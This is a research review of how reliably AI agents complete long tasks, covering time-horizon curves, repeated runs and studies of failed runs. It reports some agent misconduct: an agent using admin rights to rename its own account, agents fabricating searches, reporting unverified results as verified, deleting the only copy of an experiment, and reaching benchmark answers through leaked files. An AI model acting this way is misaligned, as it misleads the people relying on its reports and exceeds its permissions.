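The 50% horizon h is now a half-life. The success rate follows the product rule for equally reliable, independent steps, with each minute a human would need for the task counted as a step. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of one-day tasks completes 25% of two-day tasks.

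Because the formula has only one parameter per agent, it predicts that the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1.4% of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data. The formula also explains why METR found almost the same doubling time for both horizons, 212 and 213 days, since halving the hazard rate doubles them both.

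Ord drew exponential curves through the results of six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, which have an extra parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. He did not make a formal statistical comparison of the curves, but called for one.

Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would give only 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which is the correct value for six hours, so the contrast is greater than he suggests.) People may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but the data also pooled people of different abilities, which by itself would make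 success fall more slowly than an exponential.

### Evidence for a falling hazard

Gus Hamilton made a formal comparison in a blog post of January 2026. He fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

p(t) = 0.5^((t/h)ᵃ).

The number a is called the shape. A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. The hazard falls as the task goes on if the shape is below 1 and rises if it is above 1, as in a machine that wears out. According to Zhao, Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

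Ord accepted the result the following month in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was more convinced by every model's shape parameter being significantly below 1 than by the better fit, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He noted that most agents' shape parameters were close to 0.6 and had hardly changed as models improved, and that progress had come from lower hazard rates at every length.

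OpenAI's estimates for its own researchers' work show a similar pattern. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. If the longer tasks take twice as long on average, a constant hazard would predict a success rate of only 21% on them, the square of 46%. The estimates for March were 23% and 13%, and the same calculation would predict 5% for the longer tasks.

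The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. These are the implications for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours:

| Curve | 99% horizon | 90% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 9 minutes | 1.5 hours | 3.2 hours | 6% |
| METR's curve, b = 0.8 | 2 minutes | 38 minutes | 1.8 hours | 25% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 30 seconds | 26 minutes | 1.5 hours | 20% |

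The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two, and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. It is unclear from the data which curve to use. Ord reports that in Hamilton's comparison, METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and the Weibull gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. He slightly preferred the Weibull because he considered it more plausible in advance, but he considered all 99% horizon estimates deeply uncertain.

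More runs of the same tasks would not remove that uncertainty. At a 99% success rate, a small flaw in the test can matter more than the agent's ability. If 2% of the tasks are impossible because of a mistake in the task or its scoring program, no agent can reach 99% at any task length.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

A curve that predicts success rates well may not show how the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that some tasks are harder per minute than others, and that mixing them can make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

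Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. The hazard is constant throughout each task. The table gives the chance that the agent fails during a given hour if it has not failed earlier.

| Hour | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 2nd | 50% | 7% | 22% |
| 6th | 50% | 7% | 9% |
| 11th | 50% | 7% | 7% |

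The combined failure rate falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail sooner. After ten hours, 99.8% of the remaining runs are on easy tasks. The same effect probably explains why GPT-5.4's rate of critical failures fell in Laban and colleagues' document experiment.

METR's data cover separate tasks of different lengths and don't follow runs from hour to hour, so the failure rate for the eleventh hour comes from comparing success on 10-hour tasks (25.0% in this example) with success on 11-hour tasks (23.4%). A Weibull curve fitted to these success rates would have a shape parameter below 1, which might lead someone to conclude that the agent becomes more dependable as it works.

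Zhao shows how general the problem is. Whenever b in METR's formula is at most 1, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly the same curve. A mixture of tasks with rising hazards can produce it too. In Zhao's model, a task's chance of success is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)ᵃ),

where Z is the difficulty of the particular task, s is a fixed unit of time and a is the shape of the hazard within a task. A curve with slope b is compatible with every value of a from b upwards. Hamilton's 0.6 is therefore a lower limit on the shape within tasks, which could be 0.6, 1 or 2. Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, and fitting a Weibull curve to all the results together gave a shape of 0.53.

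This removes the evidence that the hazard falls, but it doesn't show that the hazard is constant or rising. It also leaves the table of horizons for a 10-hour agent unchanged. A company that draws tasks from the same mixture can use the combined curve whatever its cause, provided it has chosen the right curve.

### What repeated runs can add

Zhao proposes to recover the missing information by running each task twice. If the runs are independent, both succeed with probability p². Squaring p doubles the exponent in its formula, and so does making the task 2^(1/a) times as long. Two successes on a task of length t are therefore as likely as one success on a task of length 2^(1/a)t. This holds at every level of difficulty, so it also holds for the average, provided that long and short tasks have the same spread of difficulties.

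| Hazard within a task | Two successes on a 1-hour task are as likely as one success on a task of |
|---|---|
| Falling (a = 0.5) | 4 hours |
| Constant (a = 1) | 2 hours |
| Rising (a = 2) | 1.4 hours |

The mixture of hard and easy tasks passes this test, because the chance of two successes on one-hour tasks and the chance of one success on two-hour tasks are both 56%. The test therefore correctly detects the constant hazard, which is not visible in the combined curve.

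Zhao applied the test to two releases of METR's data. The older release has 170 tasks, the newer has 228, and 155 tasks are in both. The test estimates 1/a, the number of doublings in task length that have the same effect as a second run. A value above 1 indicates a falling hazard, and a value below 1 indicates a rising one. No model had a 95% interval entirely above 1 in any of the many versions of the analysis that Zhao counts as evidence. The test therefore did not detect falling hazards, which is weaker than finding evidence against them.

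For the leading models, meaning those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, many of the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. These are the numbers of leading models whose intervals lay entirely below 1:

| Runs and tasks used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

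For GPT-5 in the newer release, the estimate of 1/a was 0.46, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.76. This implies a shape of about 2.2, well above the 0.6 to 0.9 from the curve alone. But the result for the newer release disappears when the analysis excludes tasks whose human times are estimates. Zhao suggests two possible reasons, differences in the kinds of task or errors in the human times, but has not confirmed either.

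Comparing batches guards against a bias that could arise if runs METR starts together share a condition, such as a broken server. Those runs would succeed or fail together more often than independent runs, which would make a second success look easier than it is and bias the estimate towards a rising hazard. Zhao looked for this correlation and found none, but simulations showed that the check would usually miss a modest correlation of 0.1.

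Even a well-supported estimate would fit two explanations. Suppose an agent always solves some ten-hour tasks and never solves the others. Requiring a second successful run then doesn't lower the success rate, so 1/a is zero and the formula gives an extremely steep rise in the hazard. Errors might be building up during the failed tasks. The agent might equally lack a skill those tasks require, with human time being a loose measure of difficulty.

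Zhao's interpretation assumes that a task of t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one, which no one can check if each task comes in only one length. The paper proposes cutting the same task off at several points, running each version repeatedly, and deliberately adding errors, as Sinha and colleagues did. It is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results.

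### The same average with different consistency

Repeated runs test whether an agent that succeeds at a task once will succeed at it again. Two agents can have the same 80% single-attempt success rate but differ in how consistent they are on each task. For example, Agent A might always succeed on eight tasks out of ten and never on the other two, while Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task.

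| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Success on all four attempts (pass^4) | 80% | 41% |
| At least one success in four (pass@4) | 80% | 99.8% |
| Consistency score, (2p − 1)² | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent A pays the supplier correctly every month if the invoice job is one of the eight tasks it can do, while Agent B has a 41% chance of paying correctly four months in a row. A company can also learn from a few trials which jobs to withhold from Agent A, but it can't do the same for Agent B. Agent B is still the better choice if a person or program can recognise a correct result before anything irreversible happens, because repeated attempts will nearly always produce one, whereas repeating an attempt never helps Agent A.

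METR's data suggest that agents are closer to Agent A. Nguyen and Fithian compared each agent's repeated runs on each task with what METR's curve predicts if the runs are independent and the chance of success depends only on how long the task takes a human. Under those assumptions, about 60% of these sets of runs should be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Much of the apparent randomness in a fitted success rate therefore comes from stable differences between tasks of the same length. Running one task ten more times adds less information than trying ten new tasks, so Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model gives repeated runs less weight.

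The remaining variation is large enough to matter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who estimated the length of task on which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Averaged over the models, this four-run horizon was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. At that ratio, an agent with an ordinary horizon of 10 hours would have a four-run horizon of roughly four hours, compared with two and a half hours if hazards were constant within tasks.

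### Is reliability keeping up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues, who found only a small rise in reliability over 24 months, publish their results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. It combines twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs end in the same result, use similar actions in a similar order, and consume similar resources.
- Predictability covers whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates the tasks it will solve from those it won't.
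- Robustness covers whether success survives technical faults, changes to the environment, and rewording of the instructions.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how harmful the violations are.

The latest edition adds GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but reliability improved more slowly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

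Agents coped well with real technical faults, but several were sensitive to rewordings of their instructions that kept the same meaning. Across repeated runs, agents took similar kinds of action more often than they took them in the same order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Princeton's researchers attribute to larger models being able to find more possible solutions.

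Agents that fail consistently also score high for consistent outcomes, so the least accurate of the 15 agents, which solved 16.7% of tasks, scored 0.80, while an agent that solved 66.5% scored 0.69. A slower rise in consistency than in accuracy is therefore partly expected as models improve, because an agent that used to fail a task every time may at first solve it only sometimes.

The preprint's formula for the score mistakenly gave zero to any task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail. With five runs, an agent that succeeded four times scored the same as one that succeeded two or three times. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for two or three.

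The corrected score describes the observed runs, so with only five runs it overstates the reliability of an unreliable agent. If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task, all five runs will succeed about a third of the time, giving a perfect score. Over many such tasks, its score would average about 0.49, although an 80% success rate corresponds to a score of 0.36.

An audit of the harness also found three ways for agents to reach the answers to GAIA's questions. The answers were stored in a directory the agent could open, folder names revealed which benchmark it was taking, and copies of the answers were online. The researchers blocked all three and added a software component whose absence had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. An agent that looks up answers, or one that always lacks the same component, will get very consistent results, so such faults distort measurements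 of reliability as well as accuracy.

### Correlated errors or harder tasks?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, combined the two approaches by varying task length and running every task three times. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, sorted them into four groups by estimated human time, and tested ten open models with two harnesses. These are the average single-attempt success rates with the simpler harness:

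| Human time | Success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success rates fall faster with task length than they would if errors were independent, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist in it. Their main evidence is a comparison with the product rule, which gives the success rate expected if errors were independent. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. The researchers treat tasks of 30–120 minutes as about four times as long, so the expected success rate on those is 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model completed only 22%.

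When the same calculation is applied to all ten models, however, only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air fell below the prediction for that group, and the other eight exceeded it. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model succeeded 63% of the time, against a prediction of 29%. For tasks of 5–30 minutes, which Khanal and colleagues treat as twice as long as short ones, six of the ten models fell below their predictions. Average success was slightly higher in the longest group than in the one before it, which could not happen if overall success were the product of identical per-step success rates.

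The prediction also depends on how one measures task length. A factor of four roughly matches the number of actions in the software examples, where a short task takes 4–6 steps and a long one 15–25. Even the shortest task in the 30–120 minute group, however, takes a person six times as long as the longest short task. A factor of six lowers the prediction for Qwen3 30B to 19%, so its actual 22% is better than predicted. But document tasks that take a person 45–60 minutes may need only 4–8 actions, hardly more than short tasks.

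Each group also contains different tasks. One short software task is to correct a wrong number in a program, while a long one is to add login security to four parts of a web application. The long task has more steps, but it also requires knowledge that the short one does not. Partial-credit scores for software fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while those for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. If elapsed time or the number of earlier steps were the main cause of the decline, the kind of work should make less difference. The harness also stopped any run that exceeded 120,000 tokens of input, a limit that long tasks are more likely to reach.

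Correlated errors would not explain a steep decline, since errors that fall in the same runs spoil fewer runs. An appendix to *Beyond pass@1* gives a formula in which positive correlation lowers the chance of complete success, but the formula is wrong. For two steps that each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, it puts that chance at 75% at most, although both steps succeed in 90% of runs. Success can decline faster than the product rule predicts if the error rate is higher in long tasks or rises during a run before the first mistake. An agent that persists in its mistakes also loses the benefit of recovery, but this only lowers its success rate to what the product rule predicts.

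A similar problem affects the paper's claim that greater variability on long tasks is a sign of capability. A pass-or-fail result varies most when the success rate is 50% and hardly at all near 0% or 100%. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 94% of the tasks in the two shorter groups and 83% of those in the two longer ones. Those averages imply about 2.4 times as much variance on the longer tasks, and the measured ratio was 2.6, so the increase adds little information beyond the success rates. Khanal and colleagues recommend choosing models with a large increase as well as high success on long tasks, but a model that never failed would have no increase. The published tables give single-attempt success rates and not pass^k, so they don't show how often a model succeeded in all three runs of the same task.

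The study's data on early failure are more informative. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing any subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of runs in the longest group. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as a sign of correlated errors, but an agent that fails before finishing its first subtask has had little chance to accumulate them. A simpler explanation is that longer tasks are harder at the start. The only way to distinguish the two explanations is to read what the agent did before it stopped.

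## What records of failed runs show

Researchers can use an agent's trajectory to trace a visible failure back to the step that caused it, which may have happened long before. In the invoice job, the company would notice the €80 overpayment, but the error occurred three steps earlier, when the contract search returned the old price list. Repairing the payment step would not fix that search.

### The agent that renamed its account

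Wang and colleagues use the "Alex Turner" run as a worked example of this kind of tracing. It took place in the simulated software company that Xu, Song and colleagues built for *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark in which agents browse internal websites, write code and exchange messages with simulated coworkers. In full, the run went as follows:

1. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code through the company chat, then copy the code and start a server.
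2. It had administrator rights in the chat. Instead of looking Alex up in the directory, it opened the user administration page and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner".
3. It wrote a question addressed to Alex and sent it to a different colleague.
4. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Two of the results in its record contained evidence of the mistake, but it never reacted to them.
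5. The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had copied no code, and its account still had the false name.

The visible symptom is the agent's waiting, which Wang and colleagues trace to its decision to rename the account. The agent then believed that Alex had received its question, so waiting made sense. A time limit would have ended the run sooner, but the agent still wouldn't have learned where the code was.

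One could also call the misdirected message the decisive mistake, because the real Alex might have answered a message regardless of the sender's account name. The appropriate fix depends on which mistake is considered decisive. A rule against changing user accounts would have prevented the renaming, while a check on the recipient would have caught the misdirected message. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's own state would not have restored the account name, because the chat server stores it.

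### How readers locate a mistake

Researchers define the start of a failure in different ways. In *AgentRx* (2026), three annotators read runs step by step, wrote a note at every failure and picked the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When corpus, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Its labels identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest fault whose consequences lead to the failure, and that fault may come before the decisive step.

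In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) mark the first mistake and judge each step only on what the agent could have known at the time. Under that rule, an invoice agent that enters €3.70 may not have made a mistake yet if nothing in its record suggests a newer price. By Wang and colleagues' definition, the chain would already have begun with the outdated search result.

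People agree fairly well once they share a definition. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators all chose the same step in 74% of the failed runs they read. Rahman and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for the position of the first mistake. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

Language models are much worse at finding the first mistake in a failed run. Rahman and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best result was 27% on software repairs and 32% on tasks in a computer terminal. The models often came close, and GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake about half the time. They were better at judging whether a run had failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models used as judges can give different detailed causes for the same failure, even with the same inputs and definitions.

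### Ninety-five failed runs

This weakness matters for the main study by Wang and colleagues, because a language model annotated the runs. They gave each run to a separate instance of Anthropic's Claude, which read the whole record and filled in 38 fields about the fault, its spread and the reactions to it. The sample has 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how well the annotations agree with those of people following the same instructions.

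Claude placed the origin at the step identified by the existing human labels in Who&When in 40 of the 88 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. An earlier origin is compatible with the human label because the two are defined differently. Usually, when Claude chose an earlier step, a plan or list of facts there already contained the false assumption that the labelled step was based on.

In the Who&When runs, the median failure originated 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a failure's origin and its visible appearance was 67% of the run. In the full sample, 42% of failures originated in wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% originated in fabrications, such as reporting a search the agent had never performed or giving a tool an invented file path.

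The 18% figure depends partly on what agents do after they have failed. In the Alex Turner run, the misdirected message came after about 17 of the 98 actions, or 17% of the way through. If the agent had given up after five turns of waiting, the same message would have come about 77% of the way through. A low percentage therefore doesn't mean that the mistake came within the first few actions, or that the opening steps are unusually difficult.

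In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input, but the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. For example, one agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

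An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, mostly by replanning or retrying. Four of these responses partly corrected the error, and none fully corrected it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but not the false assumption behind it, so the same problem recurred in another form.

Wang and colleagues found no successful repairs partly because of how they chose the runs. They recorded a fault only if its consequences reached the final failure. If an agent had fully repaired its only serious error, its run would probably have succeeded and so would not be in the sample. The study can therefore show what failed repairs look like, but not how often agents repair their errors.

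According to the annotation, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. It would not have been enough in 56 others, because the restored agent would have reused a faulty plan, task description or stopping rule. These are judgements from reading the records, since nobody restored and reran the agents. They may underestimate how often restoring would help with faulty plans, because a model can produce a different plan the next time.

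### When the harness supplies the answer

Wang and colleagues also found failures that started outside the agents' reasoning. Who&When includes 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrating agent assigns work to others that browse the web, read files and write code. In 26 of these runs (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which ended the run. In 25 of the 26, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

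A text search of all 184 records found these crashes, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in only four of the 25 runs with a substitute answer. In the other 21 they blamed another agent, usually the one that browses the web.

The content filter is in series with the agents, so once it stops the orchestrator, skill at browsing can no longer affect the outcome. In those 25 runs, the filter determined which answer the benchmark scored. It is unclear how many would otherwise have succeeded, because Claude traced the failure to an earlier fault in most of the crashed runs it annotated.

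Some studies exclude such cases from their analysis. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) planned 5,040 runs of coding agents but left out 1,197 that ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of problems with the infrastructure or the harness. This is reasonable for a study of agents' decisions, but a company that had ordered the work would count those runs as failures, whatever caused them.

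### What a category of failure leaves out

The best-known classification of agent failures is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Six human experts developed it from records of seven multi-agent systems, and Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.88 for agreement between annotators. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes these shares from an early version based on more than 200 runs:

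| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | An agent disobeys the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent ignores what another has told it |
| Verification | 21% | An agent approves a wrong result |

The shares describe those seven systems and the models they used at the time. The middle category largely doesn't apply to a job like the invoice example, because a single agent can't misunderstand another agent. The later conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers more than 1,600 runs, which a language model helped to label.

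High agreement on a failure's category doesn't imply agreement on its cause. Claude also assigned MAST labels to the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied and found incorrect verification in 44. Of those 44 failures, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a garbled handover between agents, four with a misread result and two with a defective task description.

Each origin needs a different check. A verifier that recalculates 400 × €3.70 will confirm that €1,480 is correct. To catch the overpayment, it would have to check the source of the price. The label "incorrect verification" fits the case but doesn't indicate which check was needed.

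### How errors stay hidden

Zhao, Li and colleagues assembled a final collection of 1,794 runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. In each of the 1,184 runs that failed, they marked the error that determined the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps.

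In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong folder and found out only at step 23, when it tried to record the changes and got a message that the folder was not a repository.

Zhao, Li and colleagues say that run became "unrecoverable" at step 6, but they mean only that they saw no recovery after that point. The agent could presumably have moved the finished pages into the repository even at step 23. So the median of 12 steps marks when agents stopped correcting themselves, and they may still have had time to recover.

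They attribute 58% of the decisive errors to misuse of information that was available to the agent, and 33% to a lack of knowledge or skill. The most common single cause, at 31%, was acting on an unverified assumption, as GPT-5 did with the folder. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then reviewed each failed run and settled the labels. Their agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, but people are more likely to agree when they start from the same draft.

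Knowing how a run ended also gives a reader an advantage over anyone watching it live. Zhao, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the beginnings of runs and judge whether they had already passed the point of no return. Even when it was given the task's requirements, the model recognised at most 29% of the runs that had passed that point.

Rahman and colleagues also found silent failures among 2,518 runs on software repairs, terminal tasks and biological data analysis. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct in isolation. The most frequent mistakes were faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, but about two-thirds of these followed from an earlier mistake. Reasoning errors were more often the original mistake. Human annotators located the mistakes, and language models sorted them by type and cause.

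Mistakes also clustered. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3% of the time in software repairs and 5% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, those rates were 40% and 58%. Hard tasks may explain part of the difference, as with GPT-4's failed code edits. These rates are therefore weaker evidence of self-conditioning than the experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point and failed through several weak decisions. The preprint still has unfilled placeholders, and it describes its findings on recovery as directional. It and *Failure as a Process* both take many of their terminal runs from CodeTracer, a public collection, so the two studies are not fully independent.

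### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Records of failed runs alone can show how a fault spread, but not whether it is more common in failed runs than in successful ones. In *Failure as a Process*, 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful runs contained a visible error signal. A researcher who read only the failed runs might think these signals were a cause of failure.

| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
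|---|---|---|
| Run contained an error signal | 74% | 72% |
| Agent acted on at least one signal | 92% | 37% |

The second row presumably counts only runs that had a signal. It suggests that reacting to errors matters more than avoiding them, and 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one error. But the contrast is probably exaggerated, because for failed runs Zhao, Li and colleagues counted only reactions before the point of no return, which left those agents less time to react. Successful runs are also more likely to come from easy tasks, where an error message may be easier to act on.

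Researchers can estimate a recovery rate when the records include successful runs. In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. This rate corresponds roughly to the recovery probability r/(r + b) in Wang and colleagues' Markov chain.

The rate was 72% for software repairs and 19% for terminal tasks, although agents noticed their mistakes more often in the terminal. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test points to an error and a passing one confirms the repair. The invoice job offers little such feedback because the wrong price is a latent error.

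Successful runs can also contain serious mistakes that a study of only failed runs would miss. Rahman and colleagues searched all their runs for unsafe actions and found 65, three-quarters of them irreversible. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent needed disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment.

Comparing failed runs with successful ones can mislead if the tasks differ in difficulty. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 coding runs, cited by Zhao, Li and colleagues, long runs failed more often overall but less often once task difficulty was taken into account.

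### The same model on the same task

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compares runs of the same model on the same task, so the runs do not differ in difficulty. In the benchmark it uses, Toolathlon, 22 models each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three runs, 65% always failed, 12.5% always succeeded and 22.5% had mixed results. Lee studied the mixed combinations, where the model had shown it could do the task.

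For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A run's score is the number of tools that appear in both the run and the list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the list has five tools and a run uses four of them plus one other, the run scores 4/6, or 0.67. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. Lee estimates that a difference of that size goes with a 5-point higher chance of success.

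After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 23 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee interprets this as gradual drift and argues that it rules out a single early mistake. The main evidence is that the scores of successful and failed runs did not differ significantly until 75% of the way through.

That seems to contradict the studies that found early errors:

| Study | What it locates | Position in the run |
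|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Earliest fault that leads to the failure | Median 18% |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | Error that determines the outcome | Median step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps |
| Lee | Difference in choice of tools | Not significant before 75% |

The conflict is smaller than it appears, because an early false belief need not change which tools an agent uses. An invoice agent with the wrong price opens the same spreadsheet and calls the same payment tool as one with the right price. Lee's score doesn't count what the agent enters into the tools, so it wouldn't detect the error. The 75% mark is also less definite than it seems. The difference in scores was 0.012 at the halfway point and 0.015 at three-quarters, and only the latter was statistically significant.

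The preprint also doesn't establish that drift causes failure, although Lee, its sole author, describes the evidence as causal. A run may lack the usual tools because it has already failed. For example, an agent that gives up when it can't find the contract never reaches the payment tool. Adjusting for run length reduced the overall difference only from 0.060 to 0.053, so early failure is less likely to be the whole explanation. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved difference between runs could affect both tool choice and the result, and proposes an experiment that would redirect agents during a run.

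*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarts the agent repeatedly from each of several points in a failed software run and records how often it succeeds. A sharp fall in the success rate between two points shows where the decisive step toward failure occurred. Across 47 runs of 40 to 100 steps, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through. It was among the first five steps in four runs and was never the last step.

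These results support the view that failures begin early, without relying on a reader's judgement of what the agent could still have done. They apply only to tasks that the agent solved between about a quarter and three-quarters of the time. If an agent never solves a task, its success rate is zero from the start, so no later step can lower it.

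## How agents perform on whole jobs

Studies of failed runs can show how an agent goes wrong, but not how often it would finish a job that someone wanted done. Several studies from 2026 gave agents such jobs from start to finish, and their reported success rates vary widely, partly because some studies give credit for a half-finished job and others don't.

### Credit for parts and credit for the whole

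*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) introduces 108 office and professional tasks that an agent carries out on a desktop computer, with working imitations of email, banking and chat services. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, which resembles the invoice job, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the right amount among untidy receipts, matching it to bank charges and looking up employee details in an old report. A new email changes the claim while the agent is working.

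A scoring program compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. The partial score is the average credit earned across all tasks, and the binary score is the share of tasks that earned full credit. A finished task always has full credit, so the two scores together also give the average credit on the unfinished tasks. These are the results in per cent, with the best setting for each model:

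| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 21.5 | 19 |

Opus 4.8 finished over 50% more tasks than GPT-5.5, but the two did about equally well on the tasks they left unfinished, so they would look similar if judged only by partial scores. Partial scores are useful for measuring progress, but an expense claim with one wrong account code can earn most of the credit even though the accounts department may send it back.

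Agents' successes are also concentrated in certain tasks. If each task had 27 independent and equally hard checkpoints, an agent would have to pass about 94% of them to finish 20.6% of tasks, but Opus 4.8 earned only 55% of the credit.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models that Yuan and colleagues plotted finished a task that takes longer than 163 minutes, although partial scores stayed high. Binary scores should fall faster than partial scores as tasks get longer, because missing a single checkpoint fails the whole task. Even among tasks that take a person under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. In one task, a pop-up window moves around the screen, so its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

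These results are from June 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Later scores are comparable only if they use the same measure and a similar setup. A score is of little use without the name of its measure, because the same runs of Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on one measure and 54.8% on the other. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) covers the same 108 tasks and uses both measures, but its agents worked with a different harness that combined mouse and keyboard actions with direct shell commands. It also used the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the judge for the few checkpoints that need one, whereas Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and simulated user.

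### Two failures on one purchase order

In one task, an agent has to add approved purchases to a workbook while chat messages keep changing the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one colleague's approval. Neither failure came from being unable to read messages or edit spreadsheets.

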